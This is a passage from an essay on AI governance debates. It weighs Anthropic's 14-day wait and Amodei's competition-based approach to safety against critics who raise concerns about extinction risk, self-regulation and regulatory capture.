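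Short waits like these fit Norberg's thinking better than a six-month pause for everyone. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and other companies could try something else and compare results. Frey argues more generally that institutions also develop by trial and error, and he doubts that anyone can write rules in advance for every harm AI might do.

Amodei hopes that if engineers choose Anthropic for its safety practices, rival companies will copy those practices. He compares this effect of competition to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. He also finds Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Competition improves what customers and employees can see, but a small chance of extinction is very hard to see, and the company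 that creates it would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

Critics also distrust Amodei's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large companies can afford audits and risk assessments, but businesses with many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen give the safety advocates' answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

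Sacks has a point about fixed costs. Frey says the EU's data protection law hurt small firms more than large ones, and that AI rules could do the same. But a rule can suit big companies and still prevent a disaster, so the objection has little bearing on the danger. It is also stronger against Amodei's plan than against the 2023 letter. A pause on only the largest training runs would have held back the leading companies the most and given the smaller ones a chance to catch up.
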